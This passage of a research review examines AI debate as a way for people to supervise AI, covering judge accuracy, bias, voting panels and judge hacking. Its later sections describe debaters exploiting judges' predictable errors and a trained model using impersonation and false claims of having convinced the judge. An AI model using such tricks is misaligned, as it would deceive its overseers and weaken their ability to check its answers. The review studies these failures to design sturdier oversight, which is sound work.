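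The annotators' results agree with the model results but are much weaker evidence. They compare only three debaters, which differ in more than persuasiveness, and the two weaker ones argued a separate set of 32 questions. The annotators got similar results with both weaker debaters, even though the debaters' ratings were 139 points apart. The researchers concluded that different things persuade people and models, so a tournament with model judges may be a poor guide to which debaters people find convincing.

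| Finding | Human judges | Model judges |
|---|---|---|
| Debate beats consultancy | 88% against 78% | 76% against 54% |
| Effect of judges' questions in debate | None | Slightly harmful |
| More persuasive debaters raise accuracy | Three debaters, on different questions | 20 debaters, with three judge models |
| More persuasive consultants lower accuracy | Not shown | Shown |
| Quotations alone beat quotations with arguments | Not tested | Shown |
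| More than three rounds | Not tested | No gain in debate, some in consultancy |

### Stronger persuaders since 2024

Language models have since become very persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) analysed 18,978 text conversations. In most of them, a person or an AI system tried to change someone's mind about a British policy question. The AI systems, which included OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, shifted opinions by about 14 points on a 100-point scale. Elite competitive debaters, who had researched the topics and could win cash prizes, shifted them by about 8. The debaters were still less persuasive after two four-hour practice sessions with the same AI.

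The study did not include GPT-4-Turbo, so it cannot show how much more persuasive models have become since Khan and colleagues' experiment. It also measured changes of opinion rather than correct verdicts, and nobody argued the other side, which makes it closer to consultancy than to debate. The results are worrying for consultancy because the number of factual claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims. Listeners could also hardly tell when claims were false, since the share of false claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with their sense that the speaker had made things up.

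The AI's advantage also depended on how much it wrote. It averaged 294 words per message, compared with 54 for the elite debaters, and replied almost instantly. When Hackenburg and colleagues held it to human length and speed, which cut its output from about 1,900 words per conversation to about 350, it was no more persuasive than the debaters they had coached. Khan and colleagues limited each debater to 450 words, which might remove much of a current model's advantage. Raising the limit would give the honest debater more room for evidence, but would also let the dishonest one make more claims than an opponent could answer.

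The experiment therefore needs repeating with current models, under both short and long word limits. If extra debating skill still helps the honest side more, human judges should be right more than 88% of the time on comparable questions. If judges respond mainly to the number of claims, both debaters will gain about equally and accuracy will stay the same or fall.

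## Judges who already hold a view: COVID-19, climate and confirmation bias

The judges in the story experiments had no stake in the answers, and most began close to 50%. People who supervise AI systems will often have opinions about the question and about how far to trust the system. Two papers from 2025 tested such judges. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* recruited people for their views on COVID-19. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues told people that an AI was usually right and then asked them to check its answers.

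### Recruiting judges by what they believe

The COVID-19 researchers used Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. They approached US residents who had told the site that they were for or against COVID-19 vaccines, which left out the undecided. Of these, 650 completed a survey about vaccines, masks and the origin of the virus. The researchers shortlisted 158 who had given clear and consistent answers, then cut the list to 68, half with mainstream views and half sceptics. Sceptics believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks did not work.

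The claims and their truth labels came from Check-COVID, a dataset that checks claims in the news against scientific papers. One claim was that hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug, consistently helps patients in hospital with COVID-19. Another was that droplets from talking can hang in the air for 8 to 14 minutes. A language model screened the claims for several properties, including whether a non-expert would find both "true" and "false" believable and whether existing beliefs might sway a first guess. Another model matched claims to the survey's topics, and each judge received up to 15 of them, balanced between true and false.

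Judges first marked a claim true or false and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. They then went through three rounds with OpenAI's GPT-4o, which acted either as a consultant or as both debaters. After each round they had to write a comment of at least 50 characters. Finally, they gave a new verdict and explained it. A session took about 11 minutes.

In the story experiments, a verified quotation at least showed what the story said. Here the debaters cited web pages, some reliable and some chosen because they spread misinformation. GPT-4o had expanded the search snippets to give the debaters more to cite. Judges could not consult the sources. They often had to decide which of two sources to believe, and their existing opinions probably affect that choice more than they affect checking a quotation.

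### Debate against consultancy in each group

Judges were right in 70.1% of debates, about ten percentage points more often than in consultancies. The gap was 15.2 points for mainstream judges and a statistically insignificant 4.7 points for sceptics. These gaps are differences between the two protocols, although the paper's abstract could give the impression that they are improvements on the judges' first answers.

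The accuracies in the table are approximations calculated from the overall figure, the two gaps and the reported odds ratios between the groups. The intervals are calculated as if all the verdicts were independent, so the true uncertainty is somewhat larger.

| Judges | Consultancy | Debate | Gap in points | Rough 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 56% | 71% | 15.2 | 6 to 24 |
| Sceptical | 64% | 69% | 4.7 | −4 to 14 |
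| All | 60% | 70% | 10 | 4 to 16 |

Each protocol produced 448 usable sessions, but the researchers did not assign judges to protocols at random. All 68 judged consultancies first, and the researchers then chose 51 of them for the debates, preferring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges were therefore more practised and probably better. If the 17 judges left out had been ten points less accurate than the rest, selection alone would account for about 2.5 points of the ten-point gap between debate and consultancy, and practice could account for more.

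Judges' confidence also became better calibrated after debates, with the Brier score improving from 0.272 to 0.231. After consultancies it worsened from 0.266 to 0.335, and judges were especially overconfident when they were nearly certain. Answering "50%" every time would score 0.25, so judges did slightly better than that after a debate and a good deal worse after a consultancy. These scores are less reliable because the confidence scale let a judge mark a claim true with a confidence of 20, which makes no sense as a probability when there are only two options.

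An earlier version of the paper tested climate claims on AI judges only. The published version adds human judges, who were 3.8 points more accurate with debate than with consultancy. But the climate consultant could choose its side, whereas the COVID-19 consultant had to argue for a random one. A consultant that can choose will usually pick the right answer, which makes it a harder baseline for debate to beat. The published range of 4–10% therefore combines two different comparisons, and the lower figure does not show that debate works less well on climate. A study would also need over 2,000 verdicts per protocol to detect a 3.8-point gap reliably.

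### Two readings of the sceptics' smaller gain

One reading is that sceptics hold beliefs that a debate cannot shift. They may discount any source that contradicts them, so an honest debater gains little from having better evidence. Irving and colleagues feared this failure when they warned about belief bias. If it is common, debate would help least where judges are most mistaken.

The table gives only weak support for this. Sceptics were about as accurate as mainstream judges after a debate (odds ratio 1.10, 95% interval 0.71 to 1.71). Debate improved their accuracy less mainly because they had done better in consultancy, where mainstream judges' odds of a correct verdict were about 30% lower. That difference was not significant either. If it is real, sceptics may be harder to persuade, which would protect them from dishonest consultants. Comparing each group's accuracy with honest and dishonest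 consultants would test this, since judges who are hard to persuade should resist honest consultants too.

The averages could still hide beliefs that debate did not shift. Someone who distrusts vaccines may have no opinion about droplets from talking. Sceptics might strongly resist changing their minds on the few claims that involve their convictions, but not on the rest. Sorting verdicts by the judge's first answer to each claim would show this better than sorting judges by their survey answers.

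Alternatively, the sample may have been too small to show whether sceptics benefited. Each protocol had only about 220 sceptical sessions, and the interval for the sceptics' gain includes both no benefit and one nearly as large as the mainstream judges'. The difference between the two groups' gains was not significant (p = 0.13). An 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 4.7 points would require about 1,500 verdicts per protocol, roughly seven times as many. The study would also need more sceptics, because additional verdicts from the same 34 people would reveal little about others.

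The small sample is the safer explanation. The results do not establish whether debate works equally well for both groups or worse for sceptics.

### Two ways a belief can distort a verdict

A judge may give more weight to evidence that fits an existing view, which is confirmation bias. A judge may also accept an answer because an AI gave it, which psychologists call automation bias when it goes too far. Both can lead to the same wrong verdict, so it helps to write out how a judge's belief changes. Let $p$ be the probability the judge gives to some answer:

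$$\ln\frac{p_{\text{after}}}{1-p_{\text{after}}}=\ln\frac{p_{\text{before}}}{1-p_{\text{before}}}+w\,e+d$$

The left side is the log-odds of the answer. On the right, $e$ is the strength of the evidence for the answer (negative if the evidence is against it), $w$ is the weight the judge gives that evidence, and $d$ is the change in the log-odds from knowing that the AI favours the answer. For an unbiased judge who doesn't know what the AI favours, $w=1$ and $d=0$.

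Judges can hold different prior beliefs without being biased. Suppose two unbiased judges give a claim probabilities of 20% and 80%, then see evidence that is four times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. The first moves to 50% and the second to 94%. They still disagree, and the first has moved 30 percentage points while the second has moved 14, but both gave the evidence the same weight. Comparing groups by how many points they moved can therefore suggest a bias where there is none.

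With confirmation bias, the weight $w$ is smaller for unwelcome evidence. If the doubtful judge gives the same evidence half its proper weight, they reach only 33%. The same transcript would shift believers and doubters by different amounts in log-odds, and evenly balanced evidence would push them further apart. The COVID-19 study cannot measure these effects cleanly, because the groups did not judge the same transcripts.

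Deference would instead move judges towards the AI's answer as soon as they learned it, whatever they had believed before and even if the AI gave no reasons. Hiding the AI's preference should remove the effect. In a debate between two copies of one model, the judge usually doesn't know which answer the model would have given, so deference favours neither side. In a consultancy, it favours whichever side the consultant takes. Judges' trust in a consultant that was wrong half the time could explain their worse calibration after COVID-19 consultancies, but so could good arguments for false claims.

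Some deference to the AI is reasonable. If a judge knows nothing about a question except that the AI is right 75% of the time, they should give its answer a probability of 75%, so $d=\ln 3\approx1.1$. Deference becomes a bias when the judge moves further than the AI's record justifies or stops looking for its mistakes.

### Arguments for both sides before a conversation

Recchia and colleagues ran two studies in which the AI was right on three-quarters of the questions. Participants knew only that the AI was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". Each question had two possible answers, and the subjects were medicine, two areas of law and Lojban, an invented language with a strict grammar.

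The first study had 192 participants from Prolific, who answered four questions each. They gave a probability for each answer, talked freely with GPT-3.5, then gave a new probability. Before the conversation, half of them read two AI-written arguments, one for each answer. This setup is close to a one-round debate, except that participants could then ask the model for its own answer.

| | No arguments | Arguments for both answers |
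|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | 69% | 73% |
| Average shift towards the AI's answer, in log-odds | 1.60 | 1.07 |
| Where someone starting at 50% would end after that shift | 83% | 74% |

Talking to the model raised participants' average accuracy from 55% to 71%, but this was significantly below the 75% they would have scored by always accepting the model's answer. Recchia and colleagues found no significant overall benefit from showing both arguments.

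Seeing both arguments made participants rely less on the AI's answer. It also made them significantly more accurate on questions the AI got wrong, though the researchers had not planned this comparison in advance. But they were less well calibrated, probably because people can get a good calibration score by confidently accepting, without checking, the answers of a model that is right 75% of the time.

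Participants could tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones to some extent, but still tended to end up favouring its answer when it was wrong. On average they moved towards the AI's answer by 1.51 in log-odds when it was right and 0.80 when it was wrong. Someone starting at 50% would end at 82% in the first case and 69% in the second.

Each participant had exactly one question that the AI got wrong, and 72 of the 192 participants answered it correctly. The researchers read these 72 conversations. In 20 of them, the model gave the right answer this time, and in another 12 the participant misclicked, broke the rules, already knew the answer or learned nothing useful. In the remaining 40, about one in five of all 192 cases, participants caught the model contradicting itself or worked out the answer by questioning it in several ways. Catching contradictions would work less well against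 a model that lies consistently.

The researchers told half the participants that they could earn a £6 bonus if GPT-3.5 became much more accurate on similar questions when given one of their conversations to imitate. The offer made no significant difference, and nobody earned the bonus.

### Twenty minutes of research after seeing the answer

The second study gave people more time and access to outside evidence. The 106 participants were freelancers in the UK, and each answered 48 questions over several weeks. For every question they went through the same steps:

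1. They gave a probability for each answer.
2. They read GPT-4's answer and its reasoning, and gave a new probability.
3. They searched the web for about 20 minutes, without using generative AI, and gave a final probability.

Half of them also received a list of questions from GPT-4 that might help them check its answer. The list was meant to direct their research towards possible errors, but final accuracy was 73% with it and 74% without it. Domain experts had judged only about 40% of the questions likely to be useful, which could be one reason the list did not help. Nobody in the main study saw arguments for the other answer, so the result concerns help with checking rather than debate.

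Doing research made participants more confident in the AI's answer, even when it was wrong. This also happened among the 39 who could earn $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias. They suggest that participants became more confident in the AI's conclusion whenever they found support for any of its claims, although a wrong answer can contain many true statements. For example, if an AI described a legal rule correctly but applied it to the wrong facts, a search would confirm the rule.

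The three probabilities help separate the mechanisms. Deference should act mostly in the second step, when people learn the AI's answer. A further move towards a wrong answer in the third step is harder to explain by deference alone, because people had new evidence by then. But that evidence may have been misleading. GPT-4 probably failed on questions where the obvious sources suggest the wrong answer, and an unbiased person searching the web could have gone wrong in the same way.

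Telling these explanations apart requires people who research the same questions without seeing the AI's answer. A separate group of ten did this and averaged 73%, about the same as everyone else. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 participants in the main study, while two others scored 50% and 58%. If this group did much better than the others on the questions the AI got wrong, the AI's answer was probably misleading people. However, the published comparison covers only overall accuracy, and ten people who were not randomly assigned are too few to settle the question.

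Deference can also make a method of supervision look better than it is. In the earlier work by Bowman and colleagues, people who talked to a model outperformed both the model and people working alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed those conversations and found that, on factual questions, people did worse when they talked to the model for more than one turn. Perhaps the participants did well by answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answers to the rest. This strategy doesn't require them to judge the model's arguments, and it stops working once the model can correctly answer every question the person can.

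### How often the AI is wrong

Debate gave a ten-point advantage on COVID-19 claims, but showing both arguments gave no clear overall advantage in Recchia and colleagues' first study. The COVID-19 consultant was wrong half the time, while the AI in the other study was wrong only a quarter of the time, which helps explain the difference.

Suppose that hearing both sides raises judges' accuracy from 35% to 60% when the AI is wrong, because they defer to it less. Suppose it also lowers their accuracy from 85% to 80% when the AI is right, because they sometimes reject a good answer. If $r$ is the share of questions the AI gets right, the overall change in percentage points is

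$$25\,(1-r)-5\,r$$

This is a gain of 10 points if the AI is right half the time, a gain of 2.5 points if it is right 75% of the time, and a loss of 2 points if it is right 90% of the time, though the judges behave identically in all three cases. These figures are invented. Recchia and colleagues did not find that arguments for both sides lowered accuracy when the AI was right, but Kenton and colleagues did, with language models as judges.

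The same arithmetic could explain why the advantage was smaller on climate, where the consultant chose its own side. It also means that the overall gain can be small even when the gain is large on questions where the AI is wrong, which are the cases supervision is supposed to catch.

Judges in a real debate may also guess which answer the AI prefers, even if nobody tells them. Recchia and colleagues give the example of evaluators deciding whether a powerful model is telling the truth when it claims to share human values. The evaluators know what the model would say and may have come to trust it on other subjects. A debate between two copies of the model would then no longer stop judges from deferring to the model, because they would know which copy was arguing for its own answer.

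## Panels of judges: voting, confidence weighting and discussion

Nearly every verdict described so far came from one person judging alone. Supervisors could instead ask several people to judge the same debate and combine their verdicts. AISI lists three ways to do this among its open research questions: pooling verdicts, weighting them by confidence, and letting judges talk before they decide. Carro and colleagues tried all three with both human and language-model judges.

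### When a majority helps

If three judges decide independently and each is right with probability $p$, the majority is right when all three are ($p^3$) or when exactly two are ($3p^2(1-p)$). Together that is

$$3p^2-2p^3$$

If three independent judges are each right 61% of the time, their majority is right 66% of the time, but if each is right only 41% of the time, the majority is right 37% of the time. Voting therefore moves accuracy away from 50%, up or down, and larger panels move it further. According to the Condorcet jury theorem, the majority of a large enough panel of independent judges is almost always right if each judge is better than chance, and almost always wrong if each is worse.

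Real judges often make the same mistakes, so each extra judge adds less than the theorem assumes. A standard correction gives the effective number of judges on a panel of $n$:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

Here $\rho$ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. It is 0 if their mistakes are unrelated and 1 if they always err on the same questions. With $\rho=0.2$, three judges count as 2.1 independent ones, nine as 3.5 and a hundred as 4.8. No panel can count as more than $1/\rho$ independent judges, which is 5 in this case.

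The effective number does not predict how often the majority is right, as Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) warn in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*. An invented example shows why. On 60% of questions, each judge has a 90% chance of being right. The other 40% are misleading, and each judge has only a 40% chance of being right on them. Within each type of question, the judges err independently.

| Panel | Ordinary questions | Misleading questions | All questions |
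|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 90% | 40% | 70% |
| Three judges | 97% | 35% | 72% |
| 101 judges | nearly 100% | 2% | 61% |

The largest panel does worse than one judge because most people are wrong about the misleading questions, and a large panel's vote reliably matches the majority view. The correlation between errors here is about 0.29, so by the formula the 101 judges are equivalent to 3.4 independent ones. Yet even three independent judges with 70% accuracy would reach 78%. Adding judges cancels out errors that differ from person to person, but makes a systematic error more likely to decide the verdict.

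### How far judges' errors overlap

Judges who read the same debate may make the same mistakes. Michael et al. and Khan et al. traced many wrong verdicts to honest debaters who left out important evidence or chose poor quotations. Every judge who reads such a transcript has the same incomplete evidence, so a larger panel helps little. Holding a fresh debate for each judge could help, because another transcript might include the missing quotation, but it would not correct a false belief that most judges already hold.

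The best measurements of how much judges' errors overlap come from AI judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide, among other tasks, whether one sentence follows from another. On the main set of 1,000 questions, their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. The majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never be wrong when they all agreed.

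More accurate models do not necessarily make more independent errors. Hossain and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two responses was better. Each was right more than 90% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and all three were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be. Combining six leading models with five weaker ones doubled the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8. However, the majority vote of this mixed panel was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models alone.

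Judges' errors can also lean in one direction. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that, in 14 of 20 test settings, at least 70% of AI judges' errors came from endorsing a wrong answer rather than rejecting a right one. A panel of such judges would be too lenient regardless of its size.

Kohli estimates that human panels are about twice as independent as AI panels, with 4.0 to 5.8 effective judges. This probably overstates human independence, because the estimate draws ten labels per question from a pool of 100 human answers and treats the majority of that pool as the truth. If most people misjudge a question, their shared mistake is counted as the correct answer. Debate experiments use questions whose answers do not depend on a vote, so they could measure shared errors properly if several people judged the same transcript.

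### Five conditions and two ways of voting

Carro and colleagues recruited about 690 people through Prolific and kept 507 after excluding some for reasons such as failing an attention check or answering too fast. Participants chose between two general statements on one of ten topics, such as whether humans have developed supersonic aircraft. They then chose between two specific statements and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. The researchers aimed for equal numbers of people with true and false general beliefs.

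In the supersonic example, the correct specific statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which constrained an existing market. The incorrect one is that the government supported exploratory research and later decided such flight was not viable. The researchers wrote the false statements to sound plausible and fit the false general belief. They acknowledge that no subject experts checked the statements.

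Each participant then experienced one of five conditions:

- **Consultancy:** three rounds with one AI consultant, which defended an assigned statement.
- **Debate:** a three-round debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, with at most 100 words per turn.
- **Debate with a related question:** the same kind of debate, but the final question concerned another aspect of the same topic.
- **Debate and human discussion:** an individual verdict on a debate, then a text chat of 3 to 10 minutes among two to four judges. One of the researchers coordinated the chat with neutral prompts.
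- **Debate and mixed discussion:** an individual verdict on a debate, then a chat with two language models, each arguing for one of the statements.

After the debates had been judged, the researchers formed 72 groups of three from people who had judged the same debate and calculated how each group would have voted. They did not run a separate voting condition. The table gives accuracy in percent.

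| Condition or voting rule | Number | Before | After debate or consultancy | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 people | 51.3 | 48.8 | – |
| Debate | 92 people | 41.3 | 57.6 | – |
| Debate with a related question | 89 people | 50.6 | 58.4 | – |
| Debate and human discussion | 127 people | 52.0 | 63.0 | 62.2 |
| Debate and mixed discussion | 105 people | 50.5 | 54.3 | 57.1 |
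| Majority vote | 72 groups | 43.1 | 62.5 | – |
| Confidence-weighted vote | 72 groups | 45.8 | 65.3 | – |

The numbers of people in the two discussion conditions can be calculated from the published percentages. The five conditions add up to 493 people, 14 fewer than the stated total.

### A single-judge gain that began below chance

Carro and colleagues report that debate made single judges significantly more accurate, while consultancy did not. Of the 92 people who judged a debate alone, 38 chose the right answer before the debate and 53 did afterwards. Nineteen switched from the wrong answer to the right one, and four switched from right to wrong.

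Because more of them started wrong than right, switching at random would also have raised accuracy. If a share $s$ of judges switch without regard to the truth, accuracy changes from $p$ to

$$p+s(1-2p)$$

A quarter of the judges switched answers. If they had switched at random, their accuracy would have risen from 41% to about 46%, but they switched to the right answer more often than chance would predict. A test against random switching gives a p-value of about 0.01 before any correction for multiple comparisons, so the debates probably gave these judges useful information.

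Whether the judges ended up better than a coin toss is less clear, because the 95% interval for 53 out of 92, about 47% to 68%, includes 50%. The reported p-value of 0.028 is for the judges' change from their own starting point, which was about ten points lower than in the other conditions.

Participants in the two discussion conditions also judged a debate alone before they talked to anyone, so adding them to the debate condition gives better evidence. Accuracy among the combined 324 people rose from 48.5% to 58.6%, with 58 people switching to the right answer and 25 switching away from it. The interval for their final accuracy is about 53% to 64%, so people seem to judge these debates better than chance. The 10-point gain is smaller than the 16-point gain in the debate condition alone.

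These 324 people were also about ten points more accurate than the 80 who judged consultancies, a similar gap to that in earlier experiments with human judges. But the interval is roughly −2 to 22 points, mainly because the consultancy group was small. The paper describes random assignment to questions but not to conditions, and pay differed between conditions, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

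The condition with a related question tested whether a changed belief carries over to that question. After a debate about the flight ban, for example, a judge might be asked whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. Judges were right 58.4% of the time, nearly the same as after an ordinary debate. With 89 people, however, this was not significantly above chance, and the true difference between the two debate conditions could be more than ten points in either direction.

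### What voting added

The majority vote's accuracy rose from 43.1% to 62.5%, a larger gain than single judges made. Among the 216 members of the voting groups, 43 moved to the right answer and 15 moved away from it, a net improvement of 13 points. The groups improved by 19 points, largely because majority voting lowers accuracy that is below 50% and raises accuracy that is above it. For example, if independent judges improve from 46% to 59%, a majority of three improves from 44% to 63%.

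A supervisor cares about the final verdict, so groups should be compared with single judges after the debate. The groups were right 62.5% of the time and the larger sample of single judges 58.6%. The formula predicts almost exactly this improvement for independent judges, but 72 groups are too few to establish that the improvement is real. The interval for the groups' accuracy runs from about 51% to 74%, and people in the human discussion condition had already reached 63.0% individually.

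Using a single grouping assembled afterwards also adds chance variation, because other groupings of the same answers would give somewhat different accuracies. Averaging over many random groupings would remove this variation, but not the uncertainty from having so few judges. Because the judges did not know they would be grouped, the study also could not detect whether people take less care when they know that others will vote, as they might.

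The study also shows that a majority vote can fail to correct a false belief that most members held beforehand. In half of the groups, most members started with the true general belief, and after the debate these groups were right 83% of the time. The other groups, where most members started with the false belief, improved by 22 points but were still right only 42% of the time.

### Weighting votes by confidence

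Confidence-weighted voting had the highest final accuracy, 65.3%. It gave the correct verdict for 47 of 72 groups, compared with 45 for a simple majority, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Confidence-weighted voting adds up the judges' stated confidence on each side. If two judges give 40 and 45 for one answer and a third gives 95 for the other, the third judge's answer wins by 95 to 85. In a panel of three, weighting changes the majority result only when one judge is more confident than the other two combined, which explains why the two voting rules rarely gave different results.

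If judges are independent and well calibrated, the best weight for each vote is the log-odds of its stated probability. A vote at 90% then has a weight of 2.2 and a vote at 60% a weight of 0.4, so one judge at 90% outvotes two at 60%. Under proportional weighting, the same judge would lose by 90 to 120. The log-odds rule needs confidence stated as a probability, but on Carro and colleagues' scale 0 meant "not at all confident", so a rating of 50 did not necessarily mean an even chance.

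Any rule that gives confident judges more influence works only if they are right more often. After these debates, human verdicts with a confidence of at least 85 were right 75% of the time, compared with 61% for all verdicts in the same analysis, but only 28% of verdicts were that confident. Consultancy, however, raised average confidence from 57 to 73 without making people more accurate. A persuasive dishonest debater could likewise make judges more confident in a wrong answer, and weighting would then give the misled judges more influence.

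### Why discussion added nothing

Talking to other people barely changed accuracy, with 80 of 127 people right before the discussion and 79 after it. Seven gave up the right answer and six adopted it. The discussion did raise average confidence, from 66 to 71.

Only 13 people changed their answers, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect. The 95% interval for the change runs from about −6 to 5 percentage points, ignoring that members of the same chat influence each other. The researchers also measured each person's final answer rather than a group verdict, so the result does not show whether a vote after discussion would beat a vote before it.

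Carro and colleagues had reason to expect more from discussion, since they cite an experiment by Navajas and colleagues (2018) in which one-minute conversations in small groups improved collective accuracy. But most research on crowds concerns numerical estimates and forecasts, where people can contribute different pieces of knowledge. Judges who have read the same short debate on an unfamiliar topic have little to tell each other that isn't in the transcript. Discussion might help more with long debates, where one judge can point out a passage that another missed. Such inattention contributed to many errors in the New York University debates.

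Adding AI discussants did not clearly help either. Correct answers rose from 57 to 60 out of 105. The two models in each chat had instructions to hold opposite general beliefs and argued for opposite statements, so the human in effect read a second, shorter debate. The result is therefore weak evidence of how people would do with AI colleagues that had formed their own views of the case. The participants also did not know they were talking to language models, which removed any deference they might give a known AI adviser.

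### Panels of AI judges

Carro and colleagues also ran panels of three and seven AI judges. They told each judge which general belief to hold, so that a bare majority held the true belief in half the panels and the false belief in the other half. The panels without diversity used only copies of Claude Sonnet 4, while the diverse panels used several models from different companies, with different demographic descriptions in their instructions.

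Seven judges were not significantly better than three under any rule. Majority voting among copies was correct 54% of the time with three judges and 56% with seven. Three-judge panels voted correctly 95% of the time when most of their judges had been assigned the true belief, and 12% of the time otherwise. Adding judges could hardly help, because the researchers kept the same assigned belief in the majority. The result shows how a shared error affects a vote, but it is weaker evidence about panels whose errors arise naturally. In Kohli's results, which are more relevant to such panels, extra judges also added little, with five of the nine models already supplying 90% of the full panel's effective votes.

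Requiring copies to reach consensus lowered accuracy from 49% to 44%. Part of this drop occurred because the researchers counted the 4.1% of panels that failed to agree as incorrect. If most of those panels had a correct majority before the discussion, the stalemates would account for most of the five-point loss. A stalemate is less useful than a verdict but less dangerous than a unanimous wrong verdict.

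Judges were also clearly under pressure to conform. When three copies had to agree, judges in the minority changed their answer 54% of the time and judges in the majority 5% of the time. Without that requirement, the figures were 25% and 8%. In panels of copies, minority judges with the true belief had been more confident than those with the false belief, yet they switched somewhat more often. That difference in switching was not statistically significant in the three-judge panels.

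Discussion helped only the diverse panels. Individual accuracy rose from 58% to 64% in diverse panels of seven judges, but fell slightly in panels of seven copies of the same judge. Carro and colleagues changed the models and the demographic descriptions together, so it isn't clear which mattered. They also did not test voting in diverse panels. If the majority was already more accurate than the average member before discussion, a simple vote might have produced the same improvement.

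Confidence weighting is riskier with these model judges than with people. The models were more confident in answers that fitted their assigned belief. Judges assigned the false belief therefore tended to be less confident when they were correct than when they were wrong, so weighting their votes by confidence would favour incorrect answers.

### Judge hacking

So far we have treated judges' errors as fixed features of a question, but a trained debater can look for them. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) warned that a debater might find a "bug" in the human judge, or sway the judge with promises and threats, which work as long as the judge believes them. Winning through a judge's predictable errors is now called judge hacking.

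In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a model trained without an opponent to convince an AI judge learned tricks such as impersonation and writing that the judge was already convinced. Adding an opponent made the judge harder to exploit. With a weaker judge, letting the model reply to its opponent raised accuracy nearly to the level reached with the stronger judge and no reply. More debate can therefore partly compensate for a weak judge, at least when the judge is a model.

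*Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) applies the worry to recursive debate, in which debaters repeatedly break a claim into smaller ones. According to Carro and colleagues, the paper shows that systematic errors by the judge could let dishonest debaters win, and argues on theoretical grounds that diverse juries might reduce the risk. It leaves open how to calibrate jurors' confidence, how diverse a jury should be, whether jurors should deliberate, and whether to combine people with AI systems. Voudouris and colleagues also predict that a jury will preserve a bias its members share, as happened in the panels of copies.

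Recursion makes the problem worse because the debaters influence which small claim reaches the judge. In the prime-counting debate, the halving led to a number that anyone could check. A dishonest debater would rather steer towards a claim that most people misjudge, so a judge who errs on one claim in a thousand could err in most debates.

### Protocols that allow for some systematic error

In a post for UK AISI, Geoffrey Irving proposes a protocol that allows for such errors. The protocol assumes that human judges are wrong on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the questions they might face, but that nobody knows which ones. One debater, Alice, argues that a claim is true, and the other, Bob, tries to refute it. Bob may mark up to a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the possible questions as unreliable, and whenever the debate needs a human answer to one of these, he can replace it with any answer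 he likes.

Alice can then win only with an argument that survives the worst errors Bob could choose. An argument that depends on a single human judgement fails if Bob can mark that question, but one with three separate lines of evidence, any two of which are enough, survives if he can mark only one question. Like prover-estimator debate, the protocol is safe because it rejects fragile arguments, including true ones.

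Bob cannot list every possible question, so Irving adapts the idea behind cross-examination. The system saves a copy of Bob at the start and asks it about each question as it comes up. It also tests the copy on a random sample of questions to check that it doesn't reject too many. The copy must have thought through a great deal in advance, and Irving does not know how to avoid this.

A deeper difficulty is deciding which questions the fraction refers to. Judges might be wrong on only 0.1% of the questions people ordinarily face, but if trained debaters steer towards strange questions within that 0.1%, the judges could be wrong on every question that matters. Measuring errors on the questions debaters actually reach, which developers can observe directly, avoids this mistake. It is still an assumption that the error rate on those questions is low.

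A reader of the post objected further to counting errors over all possible questions, because those relevant to any one debate are such a tiny share of the total that Bob might be able to mark all of them. Another reader asked how to measure $\varepsilon$ without the true answers. One reply was to have larger and more expert teams spend more time on a sample of questions. The other was to raise $\varepsilon$ until the system stops making progress and then lower it slightly, which its proposer admitted was not ideal. That method sets $\varepsilon$ by what is useful and does not ensure that judges err less often than $\varepsilon$ allows.

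### What a diverse panel can do against a debater who aims

A panel would make judge hacking harder if its members had different weaknesses. In a simple invented model, a dishonest debater can choose from 50 false claims and knows how each judge would react to each one. Each claim has an independent 10% chance of fooling each judge.

| Panel | Chance that a given claim fools the majority | Chance that at least one of 50 does |
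|---|---|---|
| One judge | 10% | 99.5% |
| Three judges | 2.8% | 76% |
| Seven judges | 0.3% | 13% |

A panel of three judges seems to do well against randomly chosen claims, but a debater who can choose the claim can still usually find one that misleads the panel. Seven judges offer much better protection, and drawing new judges for every debate would prevent debaters from learning individual judges' weaknesses.

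If 1% of the claims fool every judge, the debater has at least one such claim among the 50 about 40% of the time, and enlarging the panel can't lower that figure. Training would make this worse, because a debater rewarded for winning the panel's vote would learn to prefer these claims. Discussion would help only if at least one judge noticed the error and could persuade the rest.

A panel is usefully diverse only if its judges make different errors on the claims debaters are likely to use. Recruiting across nationalities, professions or AI companies does not guarantee this, and models from competing companies have been found to share errors. Where supervisors can identify a relevant belief in advance, they can recruit people on both sides of it, as the COVID-19 researchers did. They cannot do this for a misconception that nobody has recognised. Subject experts may be the only panel members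 who do not share such a misconception, and the majority could still outvote them.

Panels also take up people's time. *AI alignment is a human problem* (Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, 2026) lists limited attention and throughput as one of five bottlenecks in human supervision. One way to save time is to call in more judges, or an expert, only when a small panel disagrees. In Kohli's main test, AI panels were right 91% of the time when unanimous and 63% when split, so disagreement identified many of the doubtful cases. However, if a debater finds an error that all the judges share, the verdict will be unanimous and no one will be called in to check it.

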